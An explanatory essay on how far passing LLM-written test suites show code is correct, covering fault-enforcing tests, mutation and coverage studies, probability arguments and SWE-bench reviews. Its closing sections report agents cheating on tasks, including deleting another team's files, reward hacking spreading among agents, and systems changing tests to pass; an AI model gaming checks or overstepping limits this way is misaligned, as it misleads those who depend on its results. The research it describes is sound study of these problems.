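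Agents that wrote tests from a specification had much lower mutation scores. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) reports that, apart from two models that did worse, 88% to 96% of the agents' tests were valid, but their mutation scores ranged from 38% to 56%. Raising the reasoning setting from low to extra-high increased the score from 31.3% to 46.5% and the cost per task from $0.45 to $2.40.

The two studies used different programs and mutants, so the gap between their results may have several causes. One likely cause is that an agent that reads the code can see every boundary and special case and write a test for each. But Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests written after faulty code catch fewer of its faults, so the suite with the higher mutation score may be worse at finding existing bugs.

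### What the tests leave out

A single percentage doesn't show which behaviour the tests missed. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) breaks the results down by type of input and type of code. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote tests for 895 Java functions chosen from the most complex 5% of a large sample. Each model used four ways of generating tests, which produced 14,320 complete test files, each for one function.

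Of these files, 19.7% didn't run successfully: 10.0% failed to compile, and 9.7% compiled but failed when run. Another 7.5% were placeholders from one of the generation tools, with an assertion that is always true. The overall figures make strong models look worse than they are, because one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, produced 58.6% of the unusable files. GPT-5.4 had an unusable rate of 13.4%.

About 4% of all tests failed because their expected result didn't match the function's output. Shi and colleagues treated the existing code as correct, so they counted these tests as wrong. If some of the functions had bugs, some of these tests may have been right.

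Among the tests that ran, the models supplied both true and false inputs in more than 93% of the cases that called for them. They tried unusual inputs much less often, using null (Java's marker for a missing value) in 34.8% of applicable cases, an empty input in 38.8%, and a negative number in 23.8%. In the museum example, a negative input would be `fee(-3)`, which most people testing a ticket price would probably also forget.

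These percentages somewhat understate how thorough the tests are. Shi and colleagues decided which inputs a function needed mainly from the types of its parameters, so they expected tests to include a negative number for every numeric parameter, even where negative numbers made no sense. Their analysis also couldn't determine the value of 29.3% of the inputs in the tests, so it may have missed some cases that the tests did cover.

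The prompt made a large difference. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4 tested null inputs in 33% of applicable cases. When it had to plan its tests before writing them, that rose to 66%, and a round of mutation feedback raised it to 69%. The effect was larger for the exact value in a comparison, such as 12 in `age < 12`. The four models tested that value in 20% to 50% of cases with a plain prompt, and in 88% to 100% with planning and mutation feedback. These methods therefore make a test of the museum's age boundary more likely, although the expected price in that test may still be wrong.

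The tests were weakest on exception handlers, the code that runs when something goes wrong. Shi and colleagues emptied each handler and checked whether a test failed. One did about one time in ten, a score of 0.100. The score was 0.312 for default cases, which run when an input matches none of the listed options. Some handlers may only write to a log, and emptying those might not change anything a unit test would normally check. Even so, the score is low enough that a reviewer should not assume the tests check the error handling.

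When the tests did reach a return value, they usually checked it well. Their assertions caught 84% of changes to returned values and 62.5% of changes to the type of error. They were much weaker at checking the contents of complex objects. When Shi and colleagues changed the code to return an object of the right type but with default values, the tests detected the change in only 53 of 163 cases.

### Whether the scores predict bug detection

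Coverage and mutation score are useful to a reviewer only if suites with higher scores catch more real bugs. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 318 faulty methods and their corrected versions from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in 17 open-source Java projects. Eleven models from 2025 wrote tests for both versions of each method, and two of the models did so both with and without reasoning. That produced 8,268 suites with 101,123 tests. A suite caught a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected method and failed on the faulty one.

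When the models saw the corrected code, a model's average score was a good indicator of the share of bugs its tests caught. The table shows the correlation between the two, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

| Measure | Correlation with bugs caught, across models |
|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.617 |
| Branch coverage | 0.861 |
| Mutation score, out of all mutants | 0.863 |
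| Mutation score, out of mutants on code that the tests ran | 0.493 (not statistically significant) |

When Zhao and colleagues kept exactly ten tests per suite, the correlations stayed high, at 0.858 for branch coverage and 0.833 for the ordinary mutation score. But each correlation was calculated from only 13 points, one per model and mode. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.861 runs from about 0.59 to 0.96.

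Within a single model, coverage correlated only weakly with bugs caught, typically below 0.2. A likely explanation is that better models both cover more code and write better assertions, so coverage reflects differences in general ability between models but is of little use for comparing tests from the same model.

The design of this comparison also limits what it can show. Zhao and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 methods at random, along with one model's tests for them, and checked whether draws with higher average coverage also caught more bugs. The draws contained different methods, and some methods are easier to cover than others. Comparing two suites for the same program would be closer to what a reviewer would want to know.

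Earlier studies of human-written tests gave more reason for doubt. Inozemtseva and Holmes found in 2014 that much of the relationship between coverage and mutation score disappeared when they compared suites with the same number of tests. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar finding by Papadakis and colleagues for mutation score and real bugs. Larger suites tend to cover more code and catch more faults, so coverage and fault detection can rise together even if coverage is not the cause. Sion and April note that other research found that suites that kill more mutants catch more real faults, so the evidence on human-written tests is mixed.

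Zhao and colleagues found that suite size hardly mattered for model-written tests, and they think this is because of how the suites were built. The earlier studies drew tests at random from a whole project, so a larger suite automatically checked more things. A model writing tests for a single method probably writes more of them when the method has more behaviour to check.

All of these correlations come from models that saw correct code, but someone who has just received a program can't assume its code is correct. When Zhao and colleagues gave the models the faulty methods instead, coverage correlated only weakly with bugs caught, both across models and within each model. They didn't calculate mutation scores for this case because mutation testing would first have discarded every test that failed on the faulty code, including all the tests that had found the bug.

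The museum's function shows why coverage stops helping. Suppose two test suites both check ages 5, 12 and 30 and differ only in the price they expect at age 12: the first expects 10 and the second expects 0. Both have 100% statement and branch coverage, but only the second finds the fault.

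## Tests that assert the program's own mistakes

Neither coverage nor mutation score shows whether a test's expected result is right. To find out which tests help, researchers therefore run each one on both a faulty program and a correct version of it.

### Four kinds of test

Besides fault-revealing, fault-enforcing and weak tests, Charoosaei and colleagues count a fourth kind, invalid tests. The museum's function gives an example of each.

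| Kind | On the faulty program | On the correct program | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | `fee(12) == 0` |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | `fee(12) == 10` |
| Weak | passes | passes | `fee(30) == 10` |
| Invalid | fails | fails | `fee(13) == 0` |

The invalid test expects free admission at 13, which neither version gives.

How a test is classified depends on the fault as well as the test. The test `fee(30) == 10` is weak against a mistake at age 12, but it would be fault-revealing if the function charged adults 20.

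Researchers can sort tests this way because they have a correct version of the program. Someone who has just received new code sees only which tests pass and which fail on it. If the code is faulty, every passing test is either weak or fault-enforcing, and every failing test is either fault-revealing or invalid.

### A method that compares texts

Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library, once had a fault in its `StringUtils.equals` method, which should report whether two pieces of text contain the same characters. Java has several types for text, including `String` for fixed text and `StringBuilder` for text that a program is still assembling. The faulty method used `String`'s equality check, which returns true only if the other value is also a `String`. It therefore reported that "abc" in a `String` and "abc" in a `StringBuilder` were different. The corrected method compares the characters.

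Zhao and colleagues gave one model prompts for this case, Lang-14 in Defects4J, that differed only in whether they contained the faulty or the corrected method. The model wrote a test asserting that the two "abc" texts were equal when it saw the corrected method, and one asserting that they were not equal when it saw the faulty method.

Even when given the faulty code, the model produced the right test input and got only the expected result wrong. The method's name and the two identical texts made the intended answer fairly obvious, but the model followed the code.

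### Expected results follow the code in the prompt

Lang-14 is one hand-picked example. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, measured the effect with 11 models, all now old, on problems from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS. They changed only the prompt, and counted a test as correct if the official solution passed it. These are the averages over the three collections.

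| Prompt | Correct tests |
|---|---|
| Description only | 72.4% |
| Description and correct code | 73.9% |
| Description and incorrect code | 47.1% |
| Correct code only | 62.3% |
| Incorrect code only | 47.0% |

Adding correct code to the description barely raised scores, while adding incorrect code lowered them by about 25 points. When the prompt contained incorrect code, the description made almost no difference. The models apparently followed the code wherever it conflicted with the description.

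On 41 real bugs from Python projects, tests written from the corrected code caught 13.5% and tests written from the faulty code caught 7.1%. Both figures are inflated because Huang's team tried 993 bugs and kept only those for which a model had written at least one correct test. The team also found that models were less easily misled by their own faulty code than by other code with faults, which is mildly reassuring when one model writes both the program and the tests.

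Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, asked models to judge assertions instead of writing them. Each prompt paired a correct assertion from one of 24 Java projects with either the correct code or a copy containing a small injected fault. When the prompt included the whole surrounding class, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60.3% of the correct assertions shown with correct code and 46.6% of those shown with faulty code. In a later check, GPT-5-mini, a newer model that reasons before answering, accepted 92.5% and 65.4%. GPT-5-mini was much better at the task, but faulty code lowered its acceptance rate by about twice as many percentage points.

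Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs didn't change the pattern, but informative names did help. When the researchers replaced test names such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath` with `test0` and made the variable names equally uninformative, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by up to 15.4 points. A good test name describes the intended behaviour, so the model doesn't have to rely on the code alone.

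Models that are shown faulty code don't always write assertions that agree with it. Bodicoat and colleagues took tests that had exposed 36 real Java bugs, removed the assertions, and had two older models write new ones. The new assertions failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code in 53.6% of attempts when the prompt included the whole faulty class, and in 40.7% when it included only the rest of the test.

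The apparent benefit of seeing more faulty code came mainly from more of the assertions compiling. Among those that compiled, about 83% distinguished the two versions when the model hadn't seen the program's code, compared with about 70% when it had seen the class. The task was easier than usual because the models started from an input already known to trigger the bug.

In the 2026 experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, fault detection fell from 25% to about 14% when the tests were written after the code. To imitate an ordinary chat, the team inserted a faulty program into the conversation as if the model had just written it, then asked for tests. In separate runs, the team started a fresh conversation and gave the model the description, the code, or both. Compared with the description alone, fault detection was 13.2 points lower on average with both and 15.1 points lower with only the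 code. As in Huang's study, the description helped very little once the model had the code.

The team then looked for other explanations. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests when it had to question and revise its first answer, but those written with the code in view still caught fewer faults than tests written from the description alone. Line coverage was above 95% in nearly every condition. The team also measured how often a test used an input on which the faulty and correct programs give different outputs. Tests written from the description often did this least, yet they caught the most faults. Models that saw the code were at least as good at choosing such inputs, but they wrote the wrong expected output into the tests, as in the `StringUtils.equals` test.

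Deliberately vague descriptions alone also beat descriptions combined with code on MBPP, by 10.6 to 14.0 points. A poor description is therefore not a good reason to show the test writer the program.

### Injecting faults into 145 pull requests

Most of this evidence comes from short functions. In October 2026, Charoosaei and colleagues ran a larger study on three big Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They used pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers review before adding them to a project. The procedure had four steps.

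1. The researchers took 145 pull requests that the projects had accepted and made 60,780 faulty versions of the new code. Each had one small change, such as a different comparison operator, in or near the functions that the pull request had modified.
2. They ran the project's own tests and discarded every faulty version that failed, on the assumption that a developer would have noticed the fault.
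3. To remove equivalent mutants, they gave a model both the original and the changed function and up to eight attempts to write a test that told them apart. The researchers kept the 17,538 faulty versions for which it succeeded.
4. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the differences between the two. It wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six rounds to make the test pass. It never saw the correct version.

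The researchers then ran each of the 16,416 resulting tests on the faulty and the correct code.

| Kind of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests were between 3.5 and 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, tests enforced at least one injected fault. The exact rates are uncertain because many of these tests came from a few pull requests; for SciPy, the 95% interval is 8.4% to 26.2%.

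In one SciPy example, the injected fault reversed a check for whether an optional optimizer was missing, so a call with the default settings raised an error. The generated test asserted that this call should raise an error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests, depending on the project, expected an error of some kind. Excluding these tests, fault-enforcing tests still outnumbered fault-revealing ones by at least 2.6 to 1.

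### Keeping only the tests that pass

Regression-test tools usually discard tests that fail on the current code, so the tests they keep for faulty code either miss the fault or assert the faulty behavior. A better model might write more tests that reveal faults, but the tool would discard them all.

The fault-revealing tests appear in the table only because Charoosaei and colleagues kept tests that still failed after six rounds of revision. If they had discarded those tests, as is usual, fault-enforcing tests would have made up 21% of the remaining tests for SciPy, 11% for Qiskit and 29% for pandas. The revision probably also turned some fault-revealing tests into fault-enforcing ones, so the imbalance in the table comes partly from the procedure as well as from the model's judgement.

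Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that tools should report a failing test as a possible fault instead of repairing or discarding it. This would preserve the tests that expose faults, but with a model of this quality it would also produce many false alarms. Only 11% to 14% of the failing tests revealed faults and the rest were invalid, so a developer would have to investigate seven to nine failures to find one that exposed a fault. The ratio would be worse in practice, because every program in the experiment was faulty, and any failure on a correct program is a false alarm.

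### What happens as the projects change

To see whether later development would expose or break fault-enforcing tests, the researchers put each fault back into the project as it stood after each of up to 49 later pull requests and reran the test. Of the 2,480 pairs of a fault and its test, 83% to 91% in each project lasted to the end, with the test still passing on the fault and failing without it. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. The generated tests began to catch the fault in only seven cases.

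A test that asserts what some code does will normally keep passing until somebody changes that code, so this result is less surprising than it sounds. The figures don't show how long real bugs survive, because the researchers reinserted the faults each time, but they do suggest that ordinary development rarely breaks these tests. When somebody corrects the fault, the test fails, and the developer has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong.

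In a further simulation, the researchers moved through each project's history and kept adding faults and the tests that enforced them, until some versions contained as many as 24 faults. At the end, generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the faults, while the developers' own test suites detected 14% to 30%.

That last range is a minimum. Some of the developers' tests failed only when all the faults were present, so the researchers couldn't link the failure to a particular fault. Counting every such case would raise detection to between 34% and 57%. The developers' tests were also at a disadvantage, because the researchers had first removed every fault those tests caught. Charoosaei and colleagues describe the simulation as a deliberately harsh stress test, not a model of how real faults build up.

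Injected faults may also differ from real ones. The researchers found that many of the fault-revealing tests had caught obvious, unrealistic changes. Real mistakes tend to look more plausible, so the model's tests might reveal even fewer of them.

The prompts also favoured copying because they contained the code but no separate statement of what the pull request was meant to do. The study therefore measures what happens when the code is the main source of expected results. A model that also had a description might do better, although results from Huang's and Konstantinou's teams suggest the improvement would be small if the prompt still included the code. A stronger model might notice more of the faults, but GPT-5-mini's large drop is a reason not to assume this.

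### Expected results from the requirements alone

The obvious remedy is to hide the code from the test writer. Ma tried this with ten other bugs from Apache Commons Lang. For each bug, Ma compared the faulty and corrected versions and wrote a requirement in plain language. Five models then wrote oracles from the requirement and the method's header, without seeing the code. Each oracle was a short piece of Java code that computed the expected answer for any input, so it could also judge cases the requirement didn't mention.

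The best model, DeepSeek-V3, matched Ma's reference oracle on 88.9% of test cases on average, and the weakest, Mistral-7B, on 66.2%. Results varied widely by bug: all five models were perfect on a time-zone rule, but none did well on a rule for choosing a number's type by counting its digits.

The models also had trouble with a rule about whitespace, although its requirement had the best rating for clarity. Across all ten bugs, Ma found no relationship between how ambiguous a requirement was and how accurate the oracles were. (Ten bugs are too few to rule one out, and the ratings came from a single language model.)

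These scores probably overstate how well the approach would work in practice. Ma wrote each requirement after studying the correction, so the requirements described the behaviour that the faulty program got wrong. Somebody who writes a requirement beforehand doesn't know which detail will matter. An oracle that is right on 89% of test cases can also still be wrong on the one input that would expose the bug.

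*REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's report of a problem in a large project, which is closer to ordinary practice. Such reports often leave out important details. In one from the web framework Django, the user didn't say which encoding files ending in ".Z" have, and a standard coding agent guessed "Z". REAgent first has a model explore the project and write a structured requirement, with headings such as the steps to reproduce the problem, the expected behaviour and the likely cause. For the Django problem, this requirement included the correct file type.

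The model then writes a patch, meaning a change to the code, and ten test scripts. If the patch fails any script, another step checks the requirement for contradictions, gaps and ambiguities, and the model revises the requirement, the patch and the tests.

Kuang and colleagues count a test script as correct if it reproduces the original problem, passes after the official fix, and contains no regression test that fails. Plain prompting produced correct scripts 13% of the time, averaged over two models and three benchmarks. REAgent's reported average was 23% after one round and 46% after four. (The six individual results average slightly less, about 22% and 44%.)

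That is a large improvement, but it isn't evidence for hiding the code, because REAgent's model reads the existing code before it writes the requirement. The model also starts with a user's report establishing that something is wrong, which the recipient of a new program doesn't have, so it has less reason to assume the current behaviour is intended. Even so, more than half of the final scripts were incorrect.

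REAgent accepts a patch immediately if it passes all ten scripts. Because the patch and the scripts come from the same requirement, an error in the requirement can produce a wrong patch that passes them all.

### When the model misreads the requirement

Hiding the code from the model while it writes the tests doesn't help if the model misunderstands what the person wants. Even when it generates the code and tests separately, it often makes the same mistake in both. The test then requires the faulty behavior, just as it would if the model had copied the expected result from the code.

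Misreadings and similar errors are common. When Huang's team gave the models only a description, with no code to copy from, more than a quarter of the tests were wrong.

Seeing the code seems to help a model choose inputs but make it worse at working out expected results. One could therefore have a model read the code to pick the inputs, then get the expected results from the description in a fresh conversation. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports on a similar arrangement for model-written programs, with the easy faults removed. Even with inputs that triggered the faults and an explicit description of the intended behaviour, the corrected test suites caught at most about 30% of the faults. Since the inputs already triggered the faults, most of the misses presumably came from wrong or missing expected results, so a person would still have to check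 those results.

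## What a passing test suite certifies

When a test suite passes, the program has returned the expected results for the tested inputs, on one computer at one time. Suppose the museum's suite consists of `fee(5) == 0` and `fee(30) == 10`, and both pass. The recipient knows the fee the function returns for those two ages, but needs further assumptions to conclude anything about age 12 or about whether these are the prices the museum wants.

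A test's result can even depend on the time and the computer it runs on. If the museum charged half price on Sundays, the function would look up the date, and the test for age 30 would pass from Monday to Saturday and fail on Sunday. The operating system or the version of Python can also change the result. OpenAI lists this among the problems of the original SWE-bench, where such differences could make correct code fail its tests.

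Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any feasible set of tests would cover almost none of them and might miss whole classes of critical cases.

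Computers are now fast enough to test that circuit completely. A thousand processor cores, each doing a billion multiplications a second, would need about five hours. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, trying every input can prove a function correct if the number of inputs is finite. For the museum, 121 tests would cover every whole-number age from 0 to 120. But most programs take text, lists or several numbers at once. Testing every pair of 64-bit numbers at a trillion multiplications a second would take about ten billion billion years. Exhaustive testing also requires somebody to supply the right answer for every input.

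### From a pass to a correct program

Anyone who infers from a passing suite that the program is right relies on four premises:

1. The expected results are what the person who asked for the program wants.
2. The tests run the delivered code and not a stand-in for it.
3. The program handles untested inputs as well as it handles the tested ones.
4. Nobody selected or altered the tests to make them pass.

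A correct program fails a test that expects the wrong price, which reveals the mistake. But if the program makes the same mistake, the test passes, so someone who knows the museum's rule still has to check the expected price.

Stand-ins are common in ordinary testing. A mock, for instance, is an object that takes the place of some part of the program and returns preset answers. If `fee` looked up its prices in the museum's database, a test could use a mock database that always returns 10 for adults, and it would pass even if the real database contained 12. In the extreme case, the test replaces the function itself:

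```python
fee = Mock(return_value=0)
assert fee(12) == 0
```

A test that checks only its own mock passes whatever the delivered function does. Mocks have good uses, such as keeping a test from charging a real credit card every time it runs. But a pass with a mock is meaningful only if the mock behaves like the real service, so at least one test should use the service itself or a realistic copy. Emptying the function and rerunning the suite, as Pasternak and colleagues did, is an easy way to catch tests that pass whatever the function does.

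The premise about untested inputs can be defended on the grounds that programs treat inputs in groups, but a program may group its inputs wrongly. The museum's function has only two routes through it, and testing one age for each can miss the fault. In the delivered function, ages 12 and 30 both reach the line `return 10`, so a tester who goes by the code would let 30 stand for 12 and miss the fault. A tester who goes by the description will also miss it if they let 5 stand for 12, because the function returns the right price for 5. The fault is at age 12, the only age that the code and the description group differently.

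*A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications* (Bernot, 1991) treats such assumptions as the hypotheses needed to conclude from a successful test that a program is correct. The stronger the hypotheses, the fewer tests are needed. With only two tests, the museum needs a very strong hypothesis about all the ages it did not test.

Tests are meant to be used to revise a program until it passes, and the program is often better as a result. The premise about selection still holds, because a supplier who would have kept revising until the suite passed would have delivered a passing suite whether or not the program was correct. If the model changed the tests instead of the program, the program didn't improve.

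### When a passing suite proves correctness

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* that properly structured tests can show that a program has no errors. Their theorem is about rules for choosing test inputs, and assumes that the expected results are right. A rule is reliable if the test sets it allows either all pass or all fail. It is valid if, whenever the program is wrong, at least one of those sets fails.

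If a rule for choosing tests is both reliable and valid, a single passing test set proves the program correct. If the program were wrong, at least one test set allowed by the rule would fail, because the rule is valid. Every other allowed set would then fail too, because the rule is reliable. But one of them passed, so the program is correct.

For the museum's function, the rule "test one age from 0 to 12 and one age from 13 up" is valid because ages 12 and 30 expose the fault, but it isn't reliable because ages 5 and 30 pass. The rule "test ages 5 and 30" is reliable because it allows only one set, but it isn't valid because that set misses the fault. The rule "test ages 12 and 13" is both valid and reliable, but it wouldn't be valid for a function that got those two ages right and charged 20 at age 40. Whether a rule is good enough depends on which faults the program has, which the tester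 doesn't know.

Goodenough and Gerhart acknowledge that the theorem is useful in practice only if one can show that a test is reliable. They also use examples to show why running every statement, or even every path through the program, is usually not enough.

Dijkstra's answer was to prove the program correct from its text instead of treating it as a closed box. *Dijkstra's Aircraft* (Brucker, 2016) questions the habit of quoting Dijkstra to show that proof is the ideal and testing a necessary evil. A proof shows only that the program meets a written requirement, so if someone typed up the museum's rule wrongly, a flawless proof would establish the wrong prices. The proof also assumes that the machine and the software running the program work correctly, whereas a test uses both.

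### The probability that a passing program is right

Since an ordinary suite can't prove a program correct, it makes sense to ask how much more likely a pass makes it. The answer depends on three numbers. Let p be the probability that the program is right before anyone runs the tests, a the probability that a right program passes, and b the probability that a wrong one passes. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a program is right, given that it passed, is

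pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose 60% of programs are right (p = 0.6), and 90% of right programs (a = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (b = 0.3) pass their tests. Out of 1,000 programs, 600 are right, and 540 of those pass. The other 60 fail because of mistakes in the tests. Of the 400 wrong programs, 120 pass. So 660 programs pass, and 540 of them (82%) are right. A failure is even more informative, since only 60 of the 340 programs that fail (18%) are right.

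What matters is the ratio of a to b. The table keeps p at 0.6.

| Suite | a | b | Probability that a passing program is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very discriminating tests | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| The example above | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Tests that nearly every program passes | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Code and tests revised until everything passes | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

Adding tests improves the ratio only slightly. Suppose that 100 of the 400 wrong programs contain a misreading of the description that their tests share. Those 100 pass no matter how many tests the model writes. More tests could at best catch the other 20 wrong programs that passed, which would raise the ratio from 82% to 84%. A larger improvement requires expected results from a source that doesn't share the misreading.

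When a system revises code and tests until everything passes, a and b both approach 1, and the probability goes back to p, which is now the share of final programs that are right. If the model used the test reports to correct 100 of the wrong programs without breaking any right ones, p would rise from 0.6 to 0.7. The recipient would have a better program on average, but the message that all tests passed would leave the probability at 0.7. Repairing code to pass wrong tests can also lower p. If the system stops after a few rounds and reports failure, b stays below 1 and a pass is still some evidence that the program is right.

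Suppose the model leaves the tests alone and writes a new program after every failure until one passes. If it has a 60% chance of writing a correct program for every problem, 82% of the delivered programs are still correct, because the tests reject wrong programs more often than right ones. But if it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, the share falls back to 60%, because it keeps writing wrong programs for the unsolvable problems until one passes. Real models are somewhere between these extremes.

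Dijkstra points out that if each of a larger program's N parts is right with probability p, the whole program is right with a probability of about pᴺ. A program made of ten functions, each independently 82% likely to be right, is 14% likely to be right. If each function is 96% likely to be right, the program is 66% likely to be right.

### Random tests drawn from actual use

None of these calculations measures how often the function will charge the wrong price. Testing can estimate that rate with a statistical guarantee, but only if the tester picks inputs at random from those the program will receive in use.

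Suppose the program fails on a share f of those cases. The probability that n cases, drawn independently, all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 passes and no failures, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This doesn't mean that the program has a 95% chance of being that good. It means that a program with a failure rate above 1% would get through 300 such tests less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence in the same limit, the tester needs 459 passes.

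The museum could draw the ages of 300 past visitors at random and compare the function's prices with the correct prices. If 2% of visitors are twelve, the chance that none of the 300 is twelve is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so the test will almost certainly expose the fault. If only 0.5% are twelve, the chance of missing the fault is 22%. The guarantee would still be true, because 0.5% is below 1%, but a museum with 100,000 visitors a year would overcharge 500 children each year.

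This guarantee doesn't apply to hand-picked tests, because they aren't a random sample of the inputs the function will receive. The delivered function would pass fifty tests, one for each age from 13 to 62, and 3/50 would suggest a failure rate of at most 6%. But if school trips mean that half the museum's visitors are twelve, the function is wrong half the time.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition testing does not inspire confidence*, studied the usual way of picking tests by hand, in which the tester divides the inputs into classes and tries some from each. They concluded that, as people normally practise it, the method gives little reason for confidence when the tests pass. It is more useful for finding failures if the classes are narrow, reflect the failures the tester expects, and have a good chance of containing one. `fee(12) == 0` is a test of that kind. It immediately finds a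 fault that tests on 300 random visitors might miss, but if it passes, it shows only that the fee is correct for age 12.

A language model that writes unit tests tends to pick inputs that look typical or interesting rather than sampling them at random, and it usually has no record of how people will use the program. A supplier who has such a record could add a random sample from it to the tests. This is a lot of work unless correct outputs are easy to get, because somebody has to supply one for each of the 300 inputs in the sample, and any mistakes weaken the guarantee.

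The guarantee also applies only to a program that the supplier chose before seeing the results. Suppose a model writes 100 programs that each fail for 2% of visitors, and the supplier runs each one on its own random sample of 300. All the programs exceed the 1% limit, yet at least one of them has a 21% chance of passing all 300 cases. If a program fails and the model repairs it, the new version needs 300 fresh cases. Most suppliers cannot certify very low failure rates, because a limit of one in a million requires three million passes.

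### Passing code that is wrong or that maintainers reject

The tests for SWE-bench Verified problems come from the projects' own developers, and models don't see them while working. A model therefore doesn't set the expected results and normally can't revise its code to fit the tests. If passing a suite meant that a program was ready to use, code that passes these tests should be ready to use.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the evaluation organisation METR, compared test results with the judgement of maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years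 earlier, and they didn't know which patches came from a model.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so their decisions depend partly on taste or on standards that have changed. The researchers allowed for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the maintainers still would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches. Averaged over the models, the share of problems solved was 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests (standard error 2.7 points), or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

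The maintainers gave a reason for each rejection. Some passing patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could catch the first kind of fault but not bad writing. The mix of reasons also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more passing patches from it that didn't work properly. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in how well the code was written.

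The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise a patch after feedback. However, the maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. Models from late 2026 might do considerably better.

Tests can also reject correct programs. In METR's study, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems were flawed. But OpenAI's 2026 audit, which covered only some of the 500 problems, found flaws in about 82, or 16% of the full benchmark, not counting any flawed problems outside the audit.

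Most of those flaws make correct programs fail. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they check for behaviour that the description doesn't mention. For example, one problem describes a single fault in the function `nthroot_mod`. The original developers fixed three faults together and the tests cover all three, so a model that correctly fixes only the described fault fails. Flaws like these lower *a* in the probability calculation.

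OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that were almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning included details of the parameter from the project's later release notes. The patch passed, but that is weak evidence of how the model would do on a new problem.

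Weak tests, which check too little, raise b because wrong or incomplete programs can pass them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of 731 public problems that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. It estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Human reviewers identified weak tests as the main flaw in 9.4% of the 731 problems. A review by AI agents with a final human check put the figure at 4.1%. Both reviews covered only the 286 problems that an automatic filter had flagged, so they could have missed weak tests elsewhere.

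A suite also leaves some requirements untested. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies of code quality and ran new experiments on thirteen current models. The top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97% by September 2026. Yet on SusVibes, a benchmark that checks both function and security in real projects, leading agents wrote code that worked but was insecure on about four in ten tasks. A functional test suite won't reveal these flaws unless it includes tests that attack the program.

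A model can also pass by cheating, and some models cheat far more often than others. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the share of runs in which agents cheated was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the tracker's figures for other models, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These aren't rates of cheating on unit tests, because the scenarios also cover other shortcuts, such as deleting another team's files to free up space. The estimates are rough; the interval for Claude Opus 5.5, whose rate is also 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran an experiment closer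 to unit testing, telling agents from six leading models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, and 94% did so after seeing that a teammate's cheat had succeeded.

### What a supplier could disclose

A supplier can make a pass more informative without writing more tests by reporting how the program reached it. The most useful fact to report is probably the result of the first run, before any revisions. The message "all tests passed" doesn't distinguish a program that passed on the first run from one that passed because the system kept trying until it did. With the earlier numbers, the first is 82% likely to be correct and the second 60%.

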